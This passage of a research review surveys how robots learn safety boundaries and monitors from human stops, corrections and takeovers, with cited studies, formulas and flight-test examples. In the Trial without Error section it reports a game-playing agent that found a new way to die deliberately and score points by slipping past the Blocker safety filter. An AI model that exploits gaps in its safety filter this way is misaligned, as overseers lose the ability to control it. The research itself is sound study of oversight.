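where σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation. The best candidate is therefore the one whose values vary least. In the table, σ̂ is 4.6 metres for a = 8, 0.2 for a = 5 and 3.1 for a = 4.

At 20 metres per second, this supervisor takes over at 45 metres, although the car can stop in 25. If the car waits until the last safe moment to brake, the supervisor will take over needlessly every time. The car can avoid this by starting to brake slightly before 45 metres.

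The robots in McPherson and colleagues' study steered around obstacles instead of braking, so the candidates differed in their maximum turning rate. The researchers calculated value functions in advance for a library of rates between 0 and 3 (the true rate was 1) and chose the most likely rate for each person. For one participant it was 0.75. The robots moved at a speed of 3, and the radius of the tightest turn is speed divided by turning rate, so this person acted as if the robots' tightest turn had a radius of 4 units instead of 3.

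A supervisor can also make the opposite mistake and think the robots are more agile than they are. A robot that adopted this belief would turn too late. McPherson and colleagues therefore assign a prior probability of zero to every candidate whose safe set extends beyond the true one, and equal probabilities to the rest. They also rule out negative margins. In the car example, the prior excludes any braking rate above 8. The learned boundary can then be more cautious than the true boundary but never less. An engineer has to know the true dynamics to apply this prior, so the method suits a well-understood robot with an unpredictable supervisor but cannot replace labelled stops for a surgical robot in soft tissue.

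### A study with three teams of robots

McPherson and colleagues recruited 12 people and analysed the results of 11. Each participant first drove a simulated robot from the keyboard for a minute to learn how it turned. They then watched robots drive towards obstacles and chose when to intervene, which produced 440 interventions. Finally, they supervised teams of robots crossing a screen with ten obstacles on it. A robot had an 80% chance of detecting an obstacle and steering round it. Otherwise the participant had to remove the obstacle before the robot crashed. Participants lost half as many points for each removal as for a crash, and a new obstacle then appeared elsewhere, so clearing the screen was not worthwhile.

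The teams differed in when they turned. The standard team used the true safe set, and the learned team used the set fitted to the participant's own interventions. The conservative team used the true dynamics but treated each obstacle as twice its real size. A participant raised a false alarm by removing an obstacle that all the nearby robots had detected.

The model also predicts that a team will provoke more interventions if it treats states as safe where a participant had earlier intervened, because it will drive through similar states. The team's number of false alarms should therefore be proportional to the number of states it treats as safe where the participant had intervened.

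| Team | Earlier interventions in states the team treats as safe | False alarms per trial | Predicted, relative to standard | Observed, relative to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 397 of 440 | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
| Learned | 220 of 440 | 7.31 | 55% | 58% |
| Conservative | 115 of 440 | 4.68 | 29% | 37% |

The choice of safe set significantly affected false alarms (F(2, 20) = 8.72, p < 0.01). The learned team (p = 0.033) and the conservative team (p < 0.01) both had significantly fewer false alarms than the standard team, and the difference between these two teams was not significant.

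Fewer false alarms did not measurably increase trust. Participants' trust ratings for the learned and standard teams did not differ significantly (p = 0.21), and participants showed no preference between the learned and conservative teams (p = 0.8). With so few participants, the study could have missed moderate effects in either direction. It also leaves out people who overestimate the robots, because McPherson and colleagues excluded anyone whose learned set extended beyond the true one instead of applying the prior.

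The conservative team's result weakens the case for personal models. This team needed no data about any supervisor, yet it averaged fewer false alarms than the learned team. Robots can always reduce false alarms by giving obstacles more room, so a low count is not evidence that a robot has an accurate model of its supervisor. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of caution. The learned team's robots turned at the supervisor's average intervention point, and under the model, half of that person's interventions would come sooner. McPherson and colleagues note that turning two standard deviations earlier would avoid more than 97% of interventions, but they did not test this.

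A personal model could still allow shorter detours for the same number of false alarms. For 9 of the 11 participants, the learned team took tighter turns than the conservative one. But the task gave participants little reason to care about efficiency, and McPherson and colleagues suggest making it more important in future studies. Personal models are therefore most promising where efficiency matters and supervisors differ, as they did in this study. Three had learned sets much like the standard one, three had sets like the conservative one, and five preferred gradual turns that started early.

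### Stops that come too early or too late

People step in when a robot is slow as well as when it looks unsafe, but Feldman and colleagues and McPherson and colleagues both assume that they step in because it looks unsafe. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks, and they tended to take over when its progress stalled. A monitor that used these takeovers to learn where danger begins would give warnings when the robot was only hesitating.

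Experience also changes when people step in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, showed 27 people recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel, by giving the robot a new point to head for. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 people with some robotics experience and the 5 with a lot. The more experienced participants gave the robot time to sort itself out. (The analysis appears to treat each person's four interventions as independent, which overstates the strength of the evidence.)

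Jiang and colleagues then ran the simulation forward from each intervention to see whether it had helped. After novices intervened, the robot explored no more of the tunnels, on average, than it did when left alone. In one tunnel it did better alone than after human help. Novices still rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as the most experienced group (6.8), so asking supervisors how confident they are would not identify the poor interventions.

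It is less clear how people's timing changes as a robot improves. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, expect supervisors to step in later as they come to trust the robot. But Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, report that people in their earlier work corrected a robot sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when it looked more competent. In either case, a boundary learned from a clumsy early version of a policy may not match when the same person would stop a better version.

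Late stops also affect the belief model, because a slow reaction can look like a different belief. Suppose the supervisor in the table decides to take over at the same points as before but needs one second to act. The car is then 5, 13 and 25 metres from the wall at the three takeovers. The candidate a = 8 now fits best, with a margin close to zero. An engineer would conclude that the supervisor knows exactly how good the brakes are and wants no room to spare, although the supervisor still believes the brakes are weak. McPherson and colleagues include *variation* in reaction time in their noise term, but a constant delay shifts the estimate itself.

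An engineer who knows the delay can correct for it by using the state from one second earlier. This is harder when delays vary. In *Mirror Eyes* (2025), 33 people told a robot to stop when they saw it make a mistake. With one design of robot eyes, their commands for an error in the first step of the task came 2.5 to 12.7 seconds after the robot started that step.

Zhu and colleagues try to recover some of the lost information by asking the supervisor to rate how late each intervention was. The four-point scale runs from a minor mistake to a crash that was no longer avoidable. They assume that people tolerate small errors until the total over a recent window exceeds a limit, and that a distracted or trusting person has a high limit and so intervenes late. The robot then learns that a stretch of driving that made a tolerant supervisor intervene was worse than one in which a stricter supervisor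 did not.

They tested this on a simulated motorway with a human expert and more than 2,200 interventions. After training with the expert's ratings, the car crashed or left the road in 34% of runs, compared with 85% when it was trained only to imitate the expert's takeovers. An earlier method, which treats moments shortly before an intervention as bad and moments well away from one as good, failed in every run. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to late interventions, which left bad driving among the examples labelled good. When they replaced the expert's ratings with the lateness they had asked the expert to aim for, the failure rate rose to 58%. The method therefore depends on people knowing afterwards how late they were. Even accurate timing has limited value for learning a precise boundary. Wang and colleagues found that it helped a robot guess early where a person was trying to move its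 arm, but added little when the robot had to learn the exact requirements of a task.

### Lapses of attention

A labeller or supervisor can also miss an unsafe state. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline in performance as time on a task increases one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still disagree about its cause after more than 75 years.

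The evidence from tasks that resemble robot supervision is more mixed. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 people monitored a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. Significant changes in the flight settings appeared every 8 to 92 seconds, and participants had to judge whether each one followed a rule. They responded more slowly after longer waits. Their eyes showed signs of fatigue as the session went on, but their responses did not become reliably slower or less accurate. However, the researchers left out of the analysis the roughly 10% of trials that received no response, so the reported 90% accuracy excludes the failures that matter most to a safety monitor. *Mind the road*, a driving-simulator study, likewise found no overall decline in how fast people detected hazards. Detection slowed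 slightly over time when the car was partly automated, but stayed about the same when people drove themselves.

Supervisors may perform worse when they have too little to do. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people watched between three and nine simulated automated vehicles and picked out those that might need a remote driver. They did best with five to seven vehicles. Those watching only three tended to micromanage, and often called for a driver when the vehicle did not need one.

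When a monitor is calibrated on stops, the harm from missed unsafe runs depends on which ones people miss. If a labeller misses one in ten at random, the remaining stops are still a fair sample of the states they consider unsafe, so the conformal bound on the miss rate still holds. The missed runs end up among the safe examples, where they can distort the score. But lapses are unlikely to be random. A labeller who notices sudden swerves but overlooks slow drifts will produce a sample with too few slow drifts, and the bound will not apply to the mixture of failures the robot actually has. The labeller will also underestimate how often the policy fails.

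### Intermittent feedback and changing standards

In the work described so far, the supervisor's standard stayed the same, even if the signals were imperfect. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, consider an expert whose behaviour changes while the robot is in use and who gives feedback only occasionally. Their robot learns a task from demonstrations and predicts an interval for the action the expert would take at each step. If the interval becomes too wide, the robot asks for help.

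The width depends on a threshold q, which the robot adjusts whenever it sees what the expert would do:

new q = old q + (γ/p) × (err − α).

Here err is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, α is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of receiving feedback at that step. Without feedback, q stays the same. If α is 0.1, each miss raises q by nine times as much as each hit lowers it, so q settles where one action in ten falls outside the interval. Dividing by p compensates for the steps without feedback. If the expert responds one time in five, each response moves q five times as far as it would if the expert responded every time.

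This method does not require exchangeability, so the long-run miss rate approaches α even if the expert changes. The guarantee is weak in the short run, though. With a constant step size and error scores between 0 and B, the average miss rate after T steps is within

(B + γ/p) / (γT)

of the target. This can only be an average over the moments at which feedback happens to arrive, because a robot that receives none never adjusts its threshold. With B = 1, γ = 0.1 and p = 0.2, the formula gives 15/T. After 100 steps, a robot with a target of 10% could therefore still have a miss rate of 25%. Zhao and colleagues' simulated tasks lasted at most 100 steps, and the robot reset its threshold at the start of each session. They acknowledge that real deployments are finite and rely on experiments to show that the method is useful.

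In the simulation, a robot moved a cup to a place the expert preferred, and after five sessions the expert switched to a different place. With Zhao and colleagues' robot, the share of steps with expert feedback rose from about 20% to about 60% in that session. A standard method, which asks for help when several copies of the policy disagree, reached only about 30%. Its copies had all learned from the same old demonstrations, so they could agree and still be wrong about what the expert now wanted. Zhao and colleagues' robot also adapted faster after retraining. When the expert's preference changed in three smaller shifts, their robot asked for more help than the standard method only after the second shift, and about as much after the other two. In a test on a real robot arm, a person who had taught the robot to wipe a whiteboard in straight lines changed to a zigzag, and the robot again asked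 for more help.

Neither experiment used interventions whose timing people chose. In the real test, the interface prompted the person at random 20% of the time, which kept p known and constant. Left to themselves, people step in mainly when the robot is doing something wrong. Misses would then be over-represented in the feedback, and the intervals would become wider than necessary.

It is also unclear whether a monitor should follow every change. A zigzag may clean better, but a supervisor who becomes more lenient from fatigue produces the same kind of statistical shift. Feelings of safety can also change with experience. In *Integrating Perceptions* (2025), which adds a personal parameter to a measure of physical safety, participants who played the casualty in a simulated rescue felt less safe after repeated encounters with the robot.

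Feldman and colleagues suggest a way to detect changes without automatically adopting them. The engineer calculates a p-value for each new stop against the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. If the labeller starts stopping the robot in unfamiliar states, too many of them are low. A running total that grows only when the p-values are uneven can serve as an alarm. If it goes off, the engineer can keep the old warning region and start a new dataset for the later stops. The alarm does not identify the cause, since a change in the robot or its surroundings would also produce unusual stops.

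### Labellers who disagree

Two attentive people may have different standards. In a study by Feldman and colleagues, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated drone flights and flagged 52 as unsafe, some because the drone passed too close above a table. Another person might have let those flights continue.

If engineers pool the stops of two such people, the guarantee applies to the pooled stops rather than to each person separately. If each person contributes half the stops, the monitor could meet a target miss rate of 10% by missing 20% of one person's stops and none of the other's. Feldman and colleagues therefore recommend building a separate warning region for each person and checking how much of the other's data it covers. If both regions cover close to the intended share, engineers can pool the data. Otherwise, they keep both regions and have the monitor alert when the robot enters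 either one, which meets the target miss rate for each person.

With little data, the cross-check can reveal only large disagreements. If the target miss rate is 20% and the other labeller made 15 stops, a region should leave about 3 of them uncovered. But even if the two people agree perfectly and the region covers exactly 80% of unsafe states, chance will leave 6 or more uncovered about 6% of the time. Using a separate region for each person also raises the lowest miss rate available. Thirty pooled stops allow a rate as low as 1 in 31 (3.2%), while 15 stops per person allow a rate no lower than 1 in 16 (6.3%).

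The check can also report a disagreement that makes little practical difference. Suppose one labeller stops a drone two metres from a person and another waits until one metre. Each labeller's region may then miss the other's data. But a drone has to pass the two-metre mark before it reaches one metre, so the cautious labeller's monitor will already have alerted, and adding the second region causes few extra false alarms. It causes more if one labeller objects to speed and the other to closeness, because the union warns about both.

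Feldman and colleagues did not test this procedure with several people. McPherson and colleagues' study offers indirect support for a shared boundary, because their conservative team had few false alarms with 11 supervisors. But if the current supervisor is identified, the monitor can use that person's region alone and avoid warning them about dangers that only another supervisor sees.

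## Learning from blocked actions, corrections and takeovers

A person who only stops a robot shows where danger begins but not how to avoid it. If a supervisor instead steers a delivery robot left to avoid a cyclist, the correction shows that the situation was dangerous, that driving straight on was wrong, and that turning left was better. A method that records only that the supervisor intervened keeps only the first of these. Researchers have found several ways to use the other two, but this kind of feedback is harder to give. To block an action, a person only has to recognise that it is unacceptable. A correction also requires knowing which way the robot should go, and a takeover requires the skill to control it.

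### Blocking catastrophic actions

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using rewards and penalties, so the program normally has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to train a program without any catastrophic mistakes. A person checks each action before it takes effect. If the action would be unacceptable under any circumstances, the person substitutes a safe one and the program receives a penalty. Actions that are merely inefficient go ahead. Each decision becomes a labelled example for training a neural network, called the Blocker, to imitate the person. The Blocker then replaces the person as a permanent safety filter.

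Two of the authors acted as overseers for three Atari video games, slowed so a person could keep up. The catastrophes were moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defences in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Programs without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With about four and a half hours of human oversight followed by the Blocker, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

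Penalties without blocking did not work as well, because the program never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, it kept forgetting what it had learned. Even after mastering the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The filter therefore had to stay in place after training.

Road Runner was harder because the program could gain from dying. A death at the right moment let it repeat part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had probably seen too few examples like this to recognise the danger. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the training data,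 and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A program that is still learning will search for anything that earns points, including the Blocker's mistakes, which is a problem that a monitor for a fixed policy doesn't face.

Saunders and colleagues also estimated the human labour required:

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person must watch to see one such example. In Pong, this came to 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Had the program been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, they estimated at least a year.

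The overseers chose a safe substitute for each action they blocked, but the Blocker made little use of this extra information and did not learn to choose substitutes itself. In Pong it always substituted "up". This was enough because Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, which also meant that the overseers needed no skill at the games.

### Corrections that narrow down a constraint

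In Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, the person supplies a direction, such as "left" or "down". The method ignores the size of the correction, because people often push too far. The robot repeatedly plans a short path ξ that minimises a cost J(ξ), such as distance from its goal, while obeying a safety constraint g(ξ) ≤ 0. The constraint is a weighted sum of features that an engineer has chosen:

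g(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(ξ).

The robot has to learn the weights θ₁ to θᵣ.

Suppose a drone has to fly through a gate, and the only unknown is the height of the gate's top edge, which is somewhere between 0 and 8 metres. The drone starts with a guess of 4 metres. As it climbs past 2 metres, the person pushes it down. The method then rules out heights above 4 metres, because the drone was being less cautious than the person wanted. It also rules out heights below 2 metres, because Xie and colleagues assume that people correct a robot while it is still in the region they consider safe. This leaves a range of 2 to 4 metres, and the drone continues with a guess of 3.

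With several weights, the robot does the same thing in more dimensions. Xie and colleagues combine the cost and the constraint into one penalty,

B(ξ, θ) = J(ξ) − γ ln(−g(ξ)),

which rises steeply as the path approaches the safety boundary. The constant γ sets how much the boundary matters relative to the cost. They assume that a correction a points, on average, in a direction that lowers this penalty under the person's own weights. Those weights must therefore satisfy

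a · ∇B(ξ, θ) ≤ 0 and g(ξ) < 0.

Each condition rules out every set of weights on one side of a flat surface. The surface for the first condition passes through the robot's current guess, so a guess near the middle of the remaining region ensures that the condition rules out a large part of it. The robot uses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region as its guess. With r weights, where r is at least two, each correction then removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume.

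This limits how many corrections the robot can need. If the starting region has volume V₀ and the weights that would satisfy the person fill at least a ball of volume v, the limit is

K = ln(v/V₀) / ln(1 − 1/r), rounded up.

In a simulated pendulum task with two weights, the starting region was a square of area 64 and the acceptable weights formed a disc of radius 0.02, with an area of about 0.00126. It takes sixteen halvings to bring 64 below that area, so K is 16. Xie and colleagues give 17.28, apparently because they left π out of the disc's area. The robot needed about 12 simulated corrections on average, while a method that also used the size of each correction needed about 240. For a simulated arm with five weights, the formula gives a limit of 69, and the robot needed 25 to 30. If no weights in the starting region meet the person's standard, the guesses drift towards the region's edge,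 and the engineer can tell from this that the region or the features were badly chosen.

Fifteen people then tested the method. In two simulated games, they used a keyboard to guide a drone through a gate and a robot arm through a slot. They could see where the obstacles were, but the robot's controller did not have this information. An attempt failed if it took more than 25 corrections or the person gave up. People succeeded in 89.3% of attempts at each game, with an average of about 16 corrections per success. They also taught a real robot arm to pour water into a sink while moving, by pushing the arm. This worked in 84% of attempts and took about seven corrections.

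Most failures in these studies came from corrections in the wrong direction. A wrong push can eliminate the right weights, and the robot cannot restore them. A late push can do the same. If the gate's top edge were at 2.5 metres and the person pushed the drone down at 3 metres, the robot would rule out every height below 3 metres for the edge, including the correct one. Even successful teaching covered only part of the boundary. All the drone's targets were higher than the gate, so people corrected it near the top edge, and the learned constraint did not include the bottom edge. A drone sent to a target below the gate would fail.

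### Takeovers that train a policy

A takeover provides complete actions, so a robot can learn a policy from it directly. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot this way. A person holding a joystick watched each robot and took over when necessary. The method treats the person's action as one to copy, the robot action it replaced as one to avoid, and any action the person did not interrupt as acceptable.

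The robot learns a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. For each moment of a takeover, training reduces

[Q(s, human action) − 1]² + [Q(s, robot's action) + 1]²,

which pushes the value of the human action towards 1 and that of the replaced action towards −1. A second calculation passes these values back to earlier states, so the robot also learns from stretches when nobody intervened. The policy then favours actions with high values, while a further term keeps it close to what the person did. Nobody has to write a reward function.

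Each robot trained for 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and the whole process took less than 15 minutes. Peng and colleagues compared the learned policies with one trained only to imitate a similar amount of human driving. The table shows success rates for the delivery robot in a corridor, with 20 trials per test.

| Test | Imitation only | Learning from takeovers |
|---|---|---|
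| Driving straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Emergency stop | 60% | 100% |

In another task, the four-legged robot had to follow a person. It succeeded in every trial, including 20 sharp turns of a kind nobody had demonstrated. The imitation policy failed at all of those turns.

These are impressive results for seven minutes of human time, but weak evidence of safety. A robot that failed one emergency stop in eight would have about a 7% chance of passing 20 in a row. In 20 trials with a walking person, the robot failed twice, by hitting something or getting stuck.

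The assumption that human actions are worth copying is also doubtful. *Q-OIL* found that people's corrections were often poor in the same takeovers that led it to conclude that people step in when progress stalls. The corrections were worse than both the actions of a well-trained reference policy and people's demonstrations. Robots also tended to settle on different solutions from their supervisors, for example by grasping an object from the other side. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats takeovers of humanoid robots as mixed in quality. It cites evidence that a mismatch at the moment of takeover can make the robot's hand or arm jump and perform worse afterwards.

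*Q-OIL* therefore uses takeovers mainly as hints about what to try. Actions during a takeover earn a small bonus, which makes the robot explore similar ones. A robot that expected a bonus from being rescued would learn to get into trouble, so the method keeps two sets of values. One includes the bonus and guides the policy, and the other leaves it out and estimates what will happen later. The bonus has less influence as takeovers become rarer.

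On three tasks with a real arm, this approach gave success rates 10 to 50% higher than the alternatives, with almost 30% less human effort, although only one person supervised the training. It also improved a two-armed robot already trained on other data. The robot then put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of 30 attempts, while the best alternative never succeeded. On a pouring task, it succeeded in 70% of 10 attempts, compared with 30%.

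### Takeovers that train a monitor

All these methods require someone to watch the robot throughout training. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) use takeovers to train a monitor that calls a person only when the robot seems likely to fail. They assume that just before a takeover, the person judged the robot to be failing or close to it. A classifier learns to recognise these states, so the monitor can learn from examples of danger without the robot having to fail.

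At each step, the monitor also generates 200 possible futures, each ten steps long, and the classifier estimates how likely they are to end in failure. The monitor calls a person if this estimate is above a preset threshold in five of the last ten steps, or if the predicted states look very different from the original demonstrations. The person then watches and decides whether to take over. After each round of use, engineers retrain both the policy and the monitor on the new data.

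The first round has no trained monitor, so a person must supervise every run. By the third round, the robot and the person together succeeded more often than they did with the same number of interventions under ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method that asks for help in unfamiliar or risky states. The researchers also tested how well the monitor's warnings matched when a person watching continuously saw a failure coming. The last column gives the time steps that both the monitor and the person marked, as a share of those that either marked.

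| Task | Success with ThriftyDAgger | Success with the new monitor | Overlap with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 88% | 100% | 28% |
| Threading (simulated) | 78% | 99% | 32% |
| Packing coffee pods (real) | 58% | 93% | 21% |
| Gear assembly (real) | 70% | 83% | 26% |

The overlap was low, although higher than for any of the three earlier methods tested. Success rates could still be high because a warning slightly before or after the marked moment may be useful, and a person can easily repair most mistakes in these slow tasks. Neither measure gives the miss rate. Only one person took part in each task, so the results don't show how well the monitor would match other people's judgements.

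*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 12 simulated and 10 real tasks, with five operators. All the tasks share one prediction network, so the researchers don't have to train a new one for each task. The robots and operators together succeeded in more than 95% of runs. Over three rounds, the robots' success without help rose by 13% in simulation and 45% in the real world. The first round still needed full supervision, and the researchers collected 100 runs per task in each round.

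This version also adjusts the monitor's sensitivity, so that as people intervene less, a state must be less familiar to trigger a call for help. This avoids needless calls when the policy has improved, but it could also make a bad monitor worse. After the first round, operators only watch when the monitor calls them, so a monitor that misses failures will produce fewer interventions, and the adjustment will then make it even less sensitive.

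### Saving the operator's time

Another way to reduce human work is to automate the takeovers. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot arm three controllers: the policy being trained, one that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and one that follows a task plan written as code. A scheduler learns when to use each, and regularly lets the policy work alone to check its progress. A person can still override all three.

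Lin and colleagues trained the arm on five real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, in 29 to 131 minutes each. Average success was 90%, compared with 84% for HIL-SERL, an earlier system that relies on an operator for corrections. The share of training steps under human control fell from 54% to 0.8%, though the arm still had automatic or human assistance for 56% of steps. When they removed the coded plan, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested, so the engineer who prepared the plan was supplying much of the skill that had previously come from the operator.

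The share of steps under human control also understates the human's work, because a person who may have to override the robot has to watch it even when not intervening. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), which trains robot hands with the help of takeovers, uses the same share as its main measure of progress during training, so its figure also leaves out the hours spent watching.

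A person who corrects a robot or takes over from it has only seconds to act well, whereas a labeller can work from recordings and pause when unsure. But these interventions can teach the robot what to do as well as what to avoid, sometimes within minutes.

None of these methods has a calibrated miss rate. Xie and colleagues' limit applies to the number of corrections during teaching, not to later accidents. Saunders and colleagues set the Blocker's threshold low enough to catch the labelled catastrophes, but this does not bound the share of new catastrophes it will miss. The 2023 monitor uses preset thresholds. An engineer could try to calibrate such a monitor by treating the state before each takeover as an error state, like a labeller's stop. But these methods keep changing the policy, so takeovers from earlier in training are not exchangeable with future failures. It would be safer to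 train the robot with takeovers first, then freeze the policy and collect a few dozen stops from it to set the monitor's threshold. Any further training would require a new set of stops.

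## Monitors that assume a fixed operator

A robot's future failures are comparable with its past ones if its policy is frozen. An engineer can treat a human operator the same way, by assuming before the run what the person will do and leaving everything else out of the model. This is a sensible choice for some monitors, although it is crude, because no pilot repeats a manoeuvre exactly and a good pilot reacts to trouble.

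### The case for leaving the human out

A designer who models the operator needs data about operators, and any error in the model becomes an error in the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues treat independence from the operator as a general principle for safety filters. The filter processes the state of the machine and the proposed command in the same way whether a person or a neural network produced the command. Engineers therefore don't have to verify the filter again when a different pilot or controller takes over.

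Assuming a fixed operator also suits the purpose of an alert, which is to warn a pilot what will happen if they keep flying the same way. If a monitor's forecast assumed that the pilot would hear the alert and recover in time, it would predict a safe flight, and the monitor would have no reason to sound the alert.

Assuming a fixed operator also makes testing easier. A simulator can repeat one scripted manoeuvre thousands of times with different aircraft, so every difference between runs comes from the aircraft. Tests with real operators are slow, and a pilot who has already heard the alert twenty times that morning doesn't reliably show how a pilot would respond to an unexpected one.

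In flight testing, procedures can make the assumption of a fixed operator roughly true. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analysed the hazards of a proposed test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft into formation with another. The pilot of the lead aircraft has to fly a pre-planned manoeuvre with only limited deviations. The plan relies on a safety pilot in the network's aircraft to improvise, and that pilot can take control at any time.

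### Forecasting a scripted manoeuvre

The flight-test monitor that Feldman and colleagues simulated takes the fixed assumption furthest. Each simulated aircraft follows a linear model,

rate of change of x = Ax + Bu, y = Cx + Du,

where x contains the sideslip angle, roll rate and yaw rate, and u contains the positions of the ailerons and rudder. The output y is a list of six measurements, made up of x, u and the sideways acceleration. The matrices A, B, C and D describe how a particular aircraft responds to its controls. Nobody knows them exactly before the flight, so the simulator draws them at random from a known range, which could come from earlier flight data. The pilot's input is always the same rudder doublet, which reverses the rudder after one second. The real aircraft counts as one more random draw, and once its matrices are set, the script determines the whole run.

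Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor combines the three latest sets of measurements into an observation of 18 numbers. It uses more than one set because a single set would not show how the acceleration is changing. An aircraft at 0.3 g will pass the 0.5 g limit within a quarter of a second if its acceleration is rising by 1 g per second, but not if it is steady. The recent changes also contain information about the unknown matrices, so the monitor can take account of how this aircraft responds without estimating them.

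From the observation o(t), the monitor forecasts all six measurements 0.25 seconds ahead:

forecast = M o(t) + μ.

M is a table of 108 numbers and μ is a list of six. The researchers fitted both by least squares, using 50 observations from each safe run.

The monitor then compares the forecast with forecasts from earlier runs. For each unsafe run, the researchers made a forecast from the moment 0.25 seconds before the aircraft reached 0.5 g. These forecasts represent moments when the pilot should already have had an alert, while forecasts from safe runs represent moments when no alert was needed. As with stopped robots, the monitor scores a new forecast by its squared distances to the nearest unsafe and safe examples, and sets its threshold from the calibration scores. With 50 unsafe runs and a target miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 46th smallest of the 50 scores, and the lowest miss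 rate available is 1 in 51, or about 2%.

The pilot sees the p-value and should abort when the p-value exceeds the target miss rate. In one unsafe run that Feldman and colleagues plotted, it peaked about a quarter of a second before the failure, while in a safe run it stayed at its minimum.

The monitor compares forecasts with each other, although it could check whether the predicted acceleration exceeds 0.5 g. It does so because Feldman and colleagues wanted a method that also works when nobody can check the limit during flight. Safety might depend, for example, on a structural calculation that takes too long to run in the air or on a pilot's judgement of a recorded flight.

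### Results in simulation

The researchers built the monitor ten times, each time from a new dataset with 50 unsafe runs, and tested it on 500 runs. They counted a miss if no alert came at least 0.25 seconds before the failure. The miss rate stayed within the bound across the range of targets.

Feldman and colleagues also compared the monitor with four alternatives. Two applied the nearest-neighbour score without a forecast, one to the 18 raw numbers and the other to a version compressed to six. A third was a simple alarm based on the current sideways acceleration. All three gave more false alarms than the full monitor at the same target. Only the fourth did better, an alarm based on the *forecast* sideways acceleration. It uses the same linear forecast as the monitor but is also designed around the measurement that matters. Its average miss rate appeared slightly above the bound, which they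 attribute to the small number of repetitions. That is plausible with only ten.

Most of the benefit therefore came from the forecast. Engineers should use the limit when they can write it down, and the general score is useful only when they can't. Feldman and colleagues did not test such a case, although they list it as future work.

The evaluation used only a simulation of a linear model. Real aircraft often stop behaving linearly near their performance limits, which is where test flights are most dangerous. No real pilot flew the manoeuvre, judged a run or responded to an alert. Feldman and colleagues suggest adding stochastic and reactive models of the pilot, so the forecast would include the pilot's next actions.

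The present forecast implicitly assumes the pilot's next actions, because it was fitted to runs in which the pilot followed a script. At 0.9 seconds into the manoeuvre, the monitor predicts the aircraft's state at 1.15 seconds, and in every run used to fit the forecast, the pilot reversed the rudder between those times. A pilot who held the rudder for half a second longer would be flying a different manoeuvre, and the forecast could be badly wrong just when the sideways load was building up. The bound on misses would not cover that flight, because the flight would not come from the same distribution as the simulated runs. The bound also would not cover an aircraft whose characteristics lay outside the simulated range.

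### A quarter of a second in place of a pilot

This monitor represents the pilot's response to the alert only as the lead time of 0.25 seconds. Feldman and colleagues chose this figure and did not derive it from a measured reaction time. Within it, the pilot must notice the alert, decide to abort and move the controls, and the aircraft must respond.

The guarantee about alerts says little about prevented failures if this takes too long. Let ε be the target miss rate, and let q be the chance that pilot and aircraft together need more than 0.25 seconds. The share of dangerous runs that still end in a violation is then at most

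ε + q.

If q is 50%, reducing ε from 10% to 5% lowers this limit only from 60% to 55%, because a smaller ε cannot make up for a slow pilot. The true share may be smaller, since some alerts come earlier than necessary, but the simulation does not estimate q.

Flight testers normally allow much more time. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, describe the margins that US Air Force testers use for dives. The margin is roughly the time a crew has to recognise an error before it is too late to pull up. More than 8 seconds is routine, less than 4 is medium risk and less than 2.5 is high risk. Below 1.5 seconds, the aircraft needs a trusted automatic recovery system. These figures assume trained crews who are expecting trouble, and LeClair and colleagues note that nobody has validated the accident probabilities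 attached to them. (For alerts about other aircraft, civil aviation rules assume that a pilot takes five seconds to respond.)

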